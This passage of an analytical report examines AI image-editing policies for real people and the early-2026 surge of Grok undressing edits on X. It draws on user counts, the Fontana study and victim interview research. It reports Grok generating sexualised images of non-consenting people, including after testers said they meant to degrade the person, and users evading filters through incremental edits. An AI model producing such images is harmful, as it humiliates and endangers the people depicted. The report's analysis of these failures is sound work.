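Google also works mainly from a list of harms, though it refers to consent more often. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out what the chatbot should avoid producing under headings such as child safety, violence, harassment and sexually explicit material, but have no heading for pictures of real people. A fake picture of someone being arrested might count as harassment if it amounted to a malicious attack or bullying. It fits poorly under "harmful factual inaccuracies", which covers false information that could damage someone's health, safety or finances.

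The guidelines are meant to prevent "real-world harm or offence", whereas Jang wanted OpenAI to distinguish harm from offence and stop refusing requests merely because they made its staff uncomfortable.

The rules for users go further than the rules for outputs. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using its tools to facilitate non-consensual intimate imagery or to violate other people's rights, for example by using personal data without "legally-required consent". That wording requires consent only where the law already does. A help page on how Google enforces the policy is broader, and gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse. Taken literally, that would cover a holiday photograph with a stranger in it. Google presumably doesn't mean that, since its own image tools routinely edit pictures of people.

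The two companies' results are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card refers readers to the card for the general model it is based on for information about acceptable uses. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports safety and "unjustified refusals" as percentage changes from an earlier model. Google evidently tracks both kinds of error, but readers can't tell from percentage changes how often either one happens.

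### The six requests under a harm rule

Three of the six requests are easy to allow under a harm rule. The user can erase the stranger from the beach photo because the result doesn't show her. The rule allows the grandparent's portrait to be restored without the family having to work out which relative may give permission. It also allows the user to draw the politician as a clown.

The clown drawing is a harder case if it shows a shy colleague and is passed around the office, because it could then be bullying. Jang wants policies to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status. To treat the two drawings differently, the developer would have to decide who counts as a public figure, and Jang hoped the opt-out would avoid that judgement.

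The fake picture of the former partner under arrest clearly harms the person depicted, and a developer who has thought about false pictures of real people will have a rule against it. OpenAI includes fabricated and compromising depictions among the things its safeguards should stop. But an actor might want the same kind of picture for a film poster, or a man might want one of himself as a joke for his friends. Under a rule based only on the resulting image, a model has to refuse all of these requests or allow them all.

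The colleague in a swimsuit is a harder case of the same problem. Google's guideline on explicit material wouldn't obviously cover swimwear. OpenAI's 2025 safeguards against "any type of sexual deepfakes" might, depending on whether a swimsuit counts as sexual. A ban on all swimsuit edits would stop both the person playing a joke on a colleague and a swimwear company with a signed release. Only the company has consent, which a pure harm rule ignores. Even the name of the class that Google and OpenAI both forbid, non-consensual intimate imagery, refers to consent. A harm-based developer therefore needs some evidence of consent for such pictures, much as the consent-based developer needed a harm test for satire. Users can also work toward a sexual picture in small steps, each acceptable alone.

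When a harm is missing from the list, the system makes the picture, as the headscarf example shows. Once a regulator such as eSafety has pointed out the injury, a developer can add a rule, but then has to decide how it applies to a woman who has stopped wearing a headscarf and wants to update an old photograph of herself.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Jang gives two examples of requests that OpenAI's model used to refuse: making a person in a photograph heavier, and making their eyes look more Asian. OpenAI concluded that these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian, and wanted to end them.

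That is a reasonable worry about insulting whole groups, but it doesn't settle whether the edit would hurt the particular person in the photograph. An actor may be curious how he would look heavier for a role, but a woman recovering from an eating disorder may be badly hurt by a heavier version of herself in the office chat. The two pictures could look equally innocent, and the developer doesn't know about her eating disorder. The user may not know either.

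OpenAI accepts part of this. In the 2025 addendum it says users may find ways to bully someone that only the target would recognise, and that bullying is hard to distinguish from self-deprecating humour. It chose to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E, with extra caution for users who might be under 18. For the rest, it pointed to its help centre, where people can report abuse. A target who doesn't know which company's tool made the picture wouldn't know to look there.

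OpenAI's tests don't fill this gap, because they compare results with OpenAI's own policy. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements for each picture. This makes the grading more consistent, but it can't reveal that the policy left something out. If the policy says nothing about smoothing away the signs of a skin condition, the edit that upset Rhiannon Morgan would pass as safe, and refusing to make it would count as an over-refusal.

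The Images 2.5 card's treatment of real people is also odd because OpenAI opens its discussion of new risks with more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events, but reports compromising fakes of real people under the catch-all "Other" category. Some presumably count under the sexual, political or abuse headings instead.

OpenAI's only explanation is that "Other" holds "long-tail" categories, meaning ones that each account for a small share. A deeper reason may be that moderators of online content have usually sorted pictures by what they show, such as sex, gore or hateful symbols. Compromising fakes have no typical appearance, because whether a picture is one depends on who the person is and whether the event happened. The picture of the handcuffed man would be harmless if he weren't a real person. A company may also think such pictures are rare because the people in them seldom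 find out and complain.

Developers have practical reasons for not measuring harm from the depicted person's perspective. They usually don't know who is in a photograph, and identifying people in order to ask them would itself be intrusive. Developers do hear constantly from users, who can rate a picture or complain about a refusal.

Google has opened one channel for everyone else. Its help page *Report Google AI policy violations that involve your likeness* explains how people can complain if someone has used Google's tools to generate or alter their likeness without their explicit consent. They must upload the picture and take a live selfie to show that they are the person in it. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. But the form doesn't get the picture removed, and Google says it can't update complainants on its investigation. Complainants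 also need a personal Google account and must be at least 18, so a schoolgirl targeted by her classmates couldn't use the form.

### Revising the list from evidence

Defenders of the harm-based view can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a list is easy to change. Jang expected OpenAI's policies to change and argued that updating them in response to feedback "isn't failure". Google also promises to update its guidelines as it learns how people use Gemini. A developer who learns about the headscarf edit can forbid it within days, without requiring users to ask permission for edits such as brightening a wedding photograph.

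Besides revising its rules, OpenAI had by September 2026 studied how harms arise in real use and begun to judge outputs by the harm they were likely to cause, instead of just matching them to a list of categories. This should help with pictures that look innocent but cause harm, as long as someone has reported the harm to OpenAI.

The reply is weakest on this point. Users know when the system refuses them and have reason to complain, but the depicted person may never learn that a picture exists, so feedback from ordinary use will tend to make the rules more permissive. Public scandals and regulators create pressure for stricter rules, but usually only after many people have been hurt. Learning from deployment also means that the first people injured by an unlisted kind of edit provide the evidence for the rule that protects everyone else, though unlike the users, they never agreed to take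 part.

Developers could gather some of that evidence before anyone is harmed. They could pay volunteers from varied backgrounds to supply photographs of themselves, make the edits that users commonly request, and ask the volunteers which results they would object to if a colleague or a former partner had made them. Any picture that the automated grader passed but a volunteer objected to might indicate a gap in the list.

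## The view that the user is responsible, and how it fared on X

Supporters of a user-responsibility design, which allows most edits and leaves users to answer for unlawful ones, think of an image editor as a general tool, like a camera or a pen. The law punishes people who use these tools for blackmail or libel, but it doesn't require the makers to approve each picture or sentence in advance.

### The case for a permissive tool

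Unlike developers, users generally know what a picture is for, so it is hard for developers to write a harm rule that distinguishes a film-maker's fake arrest photograph from a vindictive one. A court can later find out where the user sent the picture and what he wrote underneath it, so its judgment should be more accurate than a developer's guess about what the user will do.

Refusals also block lawful speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before publication. A company's refusal to make an edit is only loosely comparable, since a company isn't a government, but it also comes before anyone has seen the picture, and the user usually gets no hearing. A cautious rule in one popular editor can take a whole kind of satire away from millions of people at once. In Hustler v. Falwell, the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's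 crude parody of a famous preacher, and an image filter could easily refuse to draw something similar.

David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, applied this reasoning to Meta's Muse Image in *Meta's AI Image Tool Pullback* (2026). He calls AI tools "the modern-day printing press" and lists satire, political commentary, art and advertising among their uses. He wants the government to punish people who use AI to break existing laws, but he opposes the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress on digital replicas of people, because he believes it would make much AI speech illegal or expose it to pressure for removal.

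Inserra accepts that many Instagram users felt they hadn't consented to Meta's feature, and treats Meta's withdrawal of it as proof that the market works, because companies drop tools that people don't want. But the people at risk of being depicted were Meta's own account holders, and Meta had a reason to keep them happy. Someone who has never used the service can't leave it, so the market protects them only if enough paying customers or advertisers object on their behalf.

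The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, makes a more detailed legal case in *Did Grok break the law?*, arguing that existing law already covers much of the abuse. Federal criminal law forbids distributing obscene material, and it forbids making or sharing sexual abuse material that involves actual children, with or without AI. Adults depicted in the images may be able to sue the user for defamation, invasion of privacy, misappropriation of their likeness or intentional infliction of emotional distress. FIRE wants these laws enforced before new ones are passed.

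FIRE does, however, hope that public pressure, damage to reputation and the risk of lawsuits will push xAI, Grok's developer, to improve its safeguards, and calls this "the preferred path". Someone can therefore agree with FIRE about what the state should do and still want the company to adopt a consent rule or a list of forbidden harms.

### How far American law protects the pictures

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current American law protects most AI images, including many harmful ones. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and Mei gives three reasons why it covers AI output. First, images and posts convey ideas, unlike a car alarm or a satnav. Second, audiences have an interest in receiving ideas, whoever or whatever produced them. Third, people build the systems and write the requests, so denying protection would ignore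 their part in the result.

Mei then considers whether sexual images fall under an exception. Under the Supreme Court's test in Miller v. California, a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Mei argues that many AI images don't meet the first condition because people make them to experiment, to parody or out of curiosity. This argument is weak because, as Mei has just explained, the test concerns the character of the work and not its maker's intentions.

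A second possible basis for restriction is the law on intimate images. Every American state forbids sharing real ones without consent, and courts have mostly upheld these laws because disclosure seriously harms the person shown. Mei doubts that this reasoning extends to fakes, since they reveal nothing private and don't assert that the person did what the picture shows. But a fake can still humiliate the person it depicts. Mei also finds no historical tradition of restricting machine-made sexual images, and the Supreme Court would want to see one before recognising a new exception.

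Mei doesn't welcome these conclusions and warns that free-speech law is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself". On Mei's reading, courts also treat a platform's choices about what to carry, rank or remove as its own protected editorial judgement. A developer that refuses to generate an image of a user's colleague in a swimsuit could presumably claim the same protection. Even if the First Amendment stops a state from imposing a consent rule on xAI, it gives xAI no reason not to adopt one itself.

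The user-responsibility view also conflicts with itself. It holds that society should tolerate a permissive tool because the law will deal with people who abuse it. But if Mei is right, much of the abuse is lawful, so users can't be held legally responsible for it. FIRE partly concedes this when it says that much "offensive or distasteful expression" remains protected.

A permissive system would carry out all six requests from the start of this report. Few people would mind if it erased the stranger, restored the grandparent or drew the politician as a clown. If a user sent the fake arrest photograph to his former partner's employer, the partner might sue for defamation. The colleague in a swimsuit and the woman whose headscarf the user removed are in a worse position, because in many places neither picture clearly breaks a law. Free-speech arguments from the United States also do not settle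 the question in other countries. Lawfare points out that X operates globally and that some of the strongest objections to Grok's pictures came from Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

X has stated the view more bluntly than the think tanks. In early January 2026 one of its users argued that blaming Grok for such pictures was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes, a comparison OutFront Magazine also describes. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owned both X and xAI, replied that using Grok to create illegal content would have the same result as uploading it. X's official safety account repeated that people who prompt Grok for illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, the account also promised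 removals, permanent suspensions and cooperation with the police.

The written terms also place responsibility on users. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, the current rules for Grok, forbids users to generate illegal content. In January, xAI's terms said that users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produced for them, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. AI Forensics objects that xAI pushed liability onto users while keeping the commercial benefit.

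### From the first reports to the edit button

By the time of that warning, X had known about the problem for eight months. In spring 2025 a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat noticed that users were replying to women's photographs on X and asking Grok to undress them. Maiberg (2025) reported the practice for the news site 404 Media on 6 May, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. Grok refused to show anyone fully nude, but would post a picture of the woman in underwear or a bikini in the same thread, where everyone could see it. Newcombe, writing for Gizmodo, said dozens of users were making these requests.

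After the 404 Media report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So xAI was able to make Grok refuse at least some of these requests in May 2025, when few people had tried making them.

In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website, which let users generate adult content, including nudity. Civil society groups warned the company in a letter that it was close to causing a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. One signatory told Reuters that they had described xAI's image generator as a nudification tool "waiting to be weaponized".

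On 24 December Musk announced that X users could now have Grok edit images and videos. Futurism dates the surge in undressing requests to 28–31 December and says that many threads became more explicit as they went on. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature rose sharply. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

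Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes what happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro. On New Year's Eve she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it wouldn't comply, but soon found nearly naked pictures of herself circulating on the site. When she protested publicly, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

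Yukari found out about the requests and, because they were public, could see who had made them. Most depicted people can't. But most of the requests that Reuters tallied had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a victim who wanted to hold a user responsible had little time to save the evidence.

### Counting the pictures

Several groups tried to measure the surge, but they counted different things. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, covers the last week of December. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the largest total, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

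| Counter | Material and dates | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 Grok images, 25 December–1 January | A Google model classified each image; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Reuters | Public requests during ten minutes on 2 January | Reporters tallied requests and replies | 102 attempts to put people in bikinis; at least 21 met in full, 7 in part |
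| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | Images Grok posted over 24 hours, 5–6 January | Count of images identified as sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | One model found women, another found sexual content; staff checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to all 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million |

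The totals are closer than they look because they cover different periods. Averaged over those periods, the Times estimate is about 8,300 sexualised images an hour and CCDH's is about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. The Times counted only images of women and described its estimate as conservative. CCDH also included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. TechSpot reports that the other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour combined.

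CCDH's estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling up gives an estimate of more than 23,000 images, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. A smaller study, CIR's *Grok'd*, started from 1,625 abusive requests on 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women.

None of these methods established whether the person shown had agreed. A classifier that looks for swimwear would also count Musk's picture of himself. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence that most people were editing pictures of somebody else. When users called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% were replying to another person's post. That figure covers every use of Grok, including questions of fact, and the person who posted a photograph isn't always the person in it. But recognisable public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown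 were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Musk's warning plainly didn't stop the surge. He issued it on 3 January, and Oh's count of 6,700 an hour began two days later. The warning may have slowed the surge a little, but nobody used the same method before and after. One reason it didn't stop the surge may be that it applied only to illegal content, and X didn't make clear where it drew that line. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that some critics were disturbed by bikini pictures of people who hadn't consented, while Musk and others took such pictures as a joke.

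### The January limits

X began to restrict the tool itself on 8–9 January, when it allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's account. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It complained that X had turned the restriction into a source of income.

On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

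The restrictions worked much better than the warning. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to less than 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of pictures but wouldn't obviously change what they showed, so X had probably started blocking requests before it announced this.

Conger and colleagues found that after the limits were introduced, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

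Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. According to their report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, they asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures and invented stories in which the person had not consented. Grok produced the pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In late January Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, though the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or nearly the same requests.

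These results count against the comparison with a pen or a camera. A camera cannot take account of what its owner says he will do with a photograph, but Grok interprets language, and the reporters had explicitly told it that the subject objected and that they meant to humiliate him. That also weakens the usual defence of a general tool, that its maker can't know what each buyer intends. The reporters avoided asking for nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law might cover, so many of the pictures may have been lawful to make.

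Reports of more explicit material continued. NBC described sexual deepfakes made with Grok in April, and X's safety team replied that it prohibited users from using its tools to undress real people. In June, WIRED found sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of Congress, hosted on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* says the material disappeared shortly after WIRED's report.

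### Fifty thousand conversations after the limits

Fontana and colleagues carried out the most careful study of Grok's public images so far. In late 2025 they asked X for data under a European law that gives researchers access to public material on large platforms. X declined, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and saved the latest conversations. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 included an image generated by Grok. The images in 1,436 of these were no longer available, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse. If X or its users had deleted the worst images first, the sample would understate the problem.

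The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to check the text of each conversation and compare the pictures. It flagged 2,643 cases in which the user had explicitly asked for synthetic intimate imagery and Grok had supplied it. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit the number of people exposed to the material.

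To validate the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.725 for the requests and 0.736 for Grok's compliance. Their disagreements were often about whether a picture was intimate or whether it showed a real person. Measured against the majority view, the model found about 98% of the true cases for each question, but it also raised many false alarms, so the later review was important.

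The 98% probably overstates how much the model caught. It is consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test. The full dataset contained about 47,000 unflagged conversations, so at that rate the model would have missed some 470 cases, nearly a third as many as the researchers confirmed. One case is too few for a firm estimate, but the true rate could well be nearer 4% than 3%. The researchers also let each annotator decide what counted as intimate, and acknowledge that this may have missed culturally specific forms of intimacy, which could easily include the removal of a headscarf.

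Most confirmed cases changed clothing. About 60% made it more revealing, 54% substituted a sexualised outfit and 42% removed clothing or increased nudity. Some altered the person's pose, the fabric, body shape or the scene. Three-quarters of cases involved at least two of these changes. Only 5% asked specifically for swimwear, which had been the typical request in January. This would be expected if X had blocked the best-known request and users had moved to similar ones, but the study has no comparable data from before the limits.

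Fontana and colleagues describe the abuse as incremental, with users making an ordinary photograph sexual through changes that may each look innocent. Some users clearly did this, asking for a further change when the first result disappointed them. But the three-quarters figure counts kinds of change, and a user can ask for several at once, so it doesn't show how often people built up to a sexual picture over successive requests. Whether the changes are requested together or one at a time, a filter that judges each phrase or garment separately will miss their combined effect.

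About 86% of the cases targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model labelled 25% of them as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These last figures are shaky because only 52% of the model's labels for people's public roles were right when the researchers checked them, compared with 99.5% for apparent gender. The named targets varied widely, and the two most frequent appeared in only 28 conversations each. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

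The researchers couldn't verify consent, though only a small minority of the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The 3.05% figure also doesn't show that the January limits reduced abuse, because the earlier counts used a much broader definition. They included any picture of a person in a bikini, while this study counted only cases with an explicit request and a matching result.

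### What banning users could achieve

The study gives the user-responsibility view some support, because a few people did much of the damage. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the dataset who had asked Grok for a picture. Nine of them accounted for 309 cases, or 20.3%. X could have removed a fifth of the confirmed abuse by suspending those nine accounts, without refusing requests from satirists. The researchers suggest that restricting such users could reduce the problem.

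But 669 of the users had only one case each in the data, and together they accounted for about 44% of the cases. A ban can't prevent a person's first offence unless the threat of it deters them. If X had detected every case immediately and banned each user after the first, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, provided that nobody returned with a new account. The other 839 cases, one for each user, would still have happened.

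Bans could work better than that in practice, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. Some users who appeared once had probably made other pictures that the sample missed, so repeat offenders may account for more of the total than the study found. But no platform detects every case immediately. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which X, after three weeks, had removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but had quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright.

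Deterrence looks weak too. By February X had restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so the users in the study had presumably given the company their payment details. These people were unusually easy to identify, and hundreds of them still publicly asked for sexual pictures of others. They may have expected X to do nothing. Cuevas and Ribeiro, whom Fontana and colleagues cite, found that a new American law hadn't suppressed activity on three forums devoted to such pictures. Stronger enforcement might change people's expectations, but it would need X's help. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against X and xAI allege that the companies obstructed police inquiries into Grok's users.

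Even swift punishment would have come too late for the people in the pictures. Before tools like Grok, someone who wanted to abuse a person in this way had to find a suitable program, supply a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere. Users could lose their nerve or run into a moderator before posting. On X, a single request did all of this, and the picture was public as soon as it was made. This also undermines X's comparison between prompting and uploading, because someone who uploads an illegal picture supplies a finished one, whereas here xAI's model made the picture and Grok's own account published it.

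A developer could keep the permissive rule but change that part of the design, sending the picture only to the user and letting them decide whether to post it. The user would then be responsible for publication in the ordinary sense, and the picture would not immediately be public. But the public thread was also how Yukari learned of the pictures and how outsiders could count them. In a private app, the company may be the only party besides the user that knows a picture exists, so holding users responsible would depend on how closely the company was willing to watch them.

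## What victims of image-based abuse report

Researchers can only interview people who, like Julie Yukari, know about the pictures of them, and so far they have mostly interviewed people whose real photographs were misused. These studies are still the best evidence of how serious the harm can be.

### Seventy-five interviews, mostly about real photographs

For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 adults between November 2017 and July 2018, 25 each from the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They recruited mainly through Facebook, Twitter and word of mouth, asked participants open questions about what had happened and how it had affected them, and searched the transcripts for recurring themes. Of the 75, 67 were women and 51 were under 30. Most had had nude or sexual images of themselves shared without their consent, and many had faced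 threats.

McGlynn and colleagues describe five overlapping harms. Social rupture is a break so complete that people spoke of their lives before and after the abuse. Anna (all the names are pseudonyms) changed her hair colour and put on weight so that nobody would recognise her. Constancy means the harm has no end, because anyone might find or repost the pictures at any time. Stephen checked his phone so often that his work suffered. Existential threat is living in fear that this will happen. Louise had faced threats to release her pictures, still didn't know whether it would happen, and had taken an overdose. Isolation covers lost friendships, lost trust and many people's decision to leave social media. Constrained liberty means a narrower life offline, as when women felt unsafe in the street and covered up more.

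Bates (2017), in *Revenge porn and mental health*, interviewed 18 women in the United States and Canada. They described loss of trust, post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and Bates saw similarities with the effects of sexual assault. McGlynn and colleagues accept such findings but argue that a list of diagnoses leaves out much of the damage. A woman who gives up social media and avoids her friends may have no diagnosable condition, so a developer who measured severity only by clinical injury would miss the harm to her.

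McGlynn and colleagues also separate the wrong, which is making or sharing the picture without consent, from the harm that follows. They hold that the wrong exists even if no harm follows, much as Kirkpatrick does for the trespasser who leaves no trace. But this is a premise of their study, not a finding from the interviews. A developer can use their findings to judge how bad the consequences may be, but not to settle whether an edit without consequences wrongs anyone.

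### How common severe harm is

Interviews with people who came forward can't show how many victims suffer this badly. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, using panels run by the polling company YouGov. (Umbach works for Google, which makes image models.) They asked whether anyone had taken, digitally altered, stolen, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of the respondent without permission since the respondent turned 18. About 22.6% reported at least one of these, and 8.0% reported an altered image.

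About 3,200 people who reported abuse answered further questions about their most significant experience, and 61.4% of them named at least one harm, most often to their mental health (33.4%). It is unclear how many of the rest were unharmed, because the list of answers had no option for "no impact". The researchers coded 274 explanations from people who chose "other", and 74% of these described no impact. Several people said that nobody had shared the picture, and one Australian man said it was army friends having a laugh. An earlier survey of 957 victims, summarised by Umbach and colleagues, found that 38.9% had neutral or positive feelings about what had happened. Victims' reactions therefore range from neutral or positive feelings to the devastation that many of McGlynn's interviewees described.

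Women reported worse effects than men. They were 1.7 times as likely to say that their mental health had suffered, and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways. But more men than women reported an altered image (9.4% against 6.6%), while Fontana and colleagues found that about 81% of the people in Grok's sexual edits appeared to be women. The survey counts only people who know about an image, which may partly explain the difference. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to find out, for instance when men share pictures among themselves. Blackmailers have also increasingly targeted men.

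The 8.0% figure also covers more than AI fakes, since the question included any digital alteration of someone's face or body. In what appears to be the same survey, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked specifically about "deepfake pornography" for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Only 2.2% said they had been victims of it, and 1.2% said someone had created such images of them. Some respondents may not have known the term. The true share in 2023 could lie between the narrow and broad figures, or above both because many people never find out. It has probably risen since, as the survey took place more than two years before X users could have Grok edit each other's photographs.

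### Fifteen people who found fakes of themselves

In June 2024 a team led by Asher Flynn of Monash University interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexual deepfakes and 10 who had made them. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened and why, and *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects. Of the 15, nine said that someone had created an image of them and eight that someone had shared one. Eight said that someone had threatened to create an image, and seven that someone had threatened to share one. Most learned of the pictures from the person responsible or from friends and relatives, but one, Poppy, got an email from a stranger with a link to a website.

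The clearest difference between these accounts and the older interviews is the work of proving that a picture is fake. Someone set up a page in Taylor's name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and put her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page and, when she told him it was fake, said he had thought it was a side job. Stella's former partner sent her fake pictures, insisted that they showed her, and told her that nobody else would know whether they did. She didn't want to explain herself to a male police officer and couldn't see how she would prove that the woman in the pictures was someone else.

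Emilia also found it hard that "no one knew that it was a fake photo". Yet she thought the man responsible had meant it as a joke and hadn't been trying to destroy her. A system that checked requests mainly for malice might not have found any in his.

Zara's anxiety began when a friend whose romantic interest she hadn't returned said he could make naked pictures of her and tell people she had sent them. Such a threat is believable because people know the tools exist and are easy to use. One developer's refusal to make the picture does little for someone in Zara's position while other tools will still make it.

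All ten perpetrators had both made and shared images. Some wanted revenge on a former partner, while others wanted to impress male friends or were curious about the technology. Several hadn't thought about the consequences, and Malik began to worry only after he got home. The threat of punishment works on people who consider it beforehand, so these accounts are a reason for models to refuse or warn users when they request an image. A warning probably wouldn't have stopped Jesse, who said he knew what harm he might do to his former partner and felt "out of control" with anger.

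### Students, teenagers and people edited by Grok

Some victims withdraw from public life because others pressure them to. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), another interview study, begins with Riya, a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi who was active in several voluntary organisations. After some of her peers circulated explicit images with her face in them, she was pressured to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to quit her studies and leave campus. Riya didn't go to the police because she doubted they could identify anyone and feared publicity and retaliation.

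*My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a similar practice. Perpetrators take everyday photographs from a person's social media accounts, turn them into sexual images and invite others to join in the humiliation. In one case, they circulated the images under a teacher's real name. The study describes the result for victims as "an ongoing condition of exposure and uncertainty", which closely resembles what McGlynn and colleagues call constancy.

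Researchers know less about teenagers. Flynn and colleagues' 2026 paper cites two surveys. In one, 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 reported experiencing sexual deepfakes. In the other, 36.3% of respondents aged 13 to 17 said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. The surveys used different methods, and neither figure can safely be used to estimate how many teenagers have experienced this.

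Evidence on how badly synthetic sexual images affect the people shown is thin. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a finding by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that 84% of teenagers and young adults think deepfake nudes harm the people shown. That figure reflects the opinions of young people in general, not the experiences of victims. The paper also reports that victims feel humiliation, anxiety and loss of control, but concludes that it isn't yet clear whether synthetic material causes its own patterns of trauma. A review for healthcare workers, *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, says only that children who are recognisable in synthetic material "may experience the same trauma" as other victims.

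Nobody seems to have published interviews with a systematic sample of people whose photos were edited by Grok. Flynn's team did its interviews about 18 months before Grok's edit button appeared. The evidence on Grok so far consists of individual accounts in the press, such as Yukari's. These accounts describe reactions similar to those Flynn's team heard, but reporters can only quote people who are willing to speak, and have little reason to quote someone who wasn't very upset.

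### Whether fakes hurt less than real photographs

The people Flynn's team interviewed about fake images described much the same anxiety, depression and shame as people whose real pictures had leaked, even though a fake reveals nothing private and the person shown can truthfully deny it. Taylor and Stella found the denial itself a burden. But someone whose real photograph leaks can't truthfully deny it, and the interviews can't show which position is worse.

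An image may still harm the person depicted even if viewers don't believe it is real. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that the face swaps of the 2010s were less realistic but still extremely harmful to the people in them. They rely on accounts from researchers, activists and journalists rather than a measured comparison.

Withdrawal looks similar among victims of fakes and victims of real intimate images. Kim left social media and group chats after fake images of her were sent to people she knew, as many of McGlynn's interviewees had done. Their reasons may differ. Advice about real intimate pictures has mostly been not to take or send them. That doesn't protect against fakes, which can be made from an ordinary portrait, so someone who wants to avoid a repeat has to keep their face off the internet. Stella now sends photographs almost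 only in private messages to close friends and family. Victims of fakes may therefore give up more of ordinary life online, but no study has tested this.

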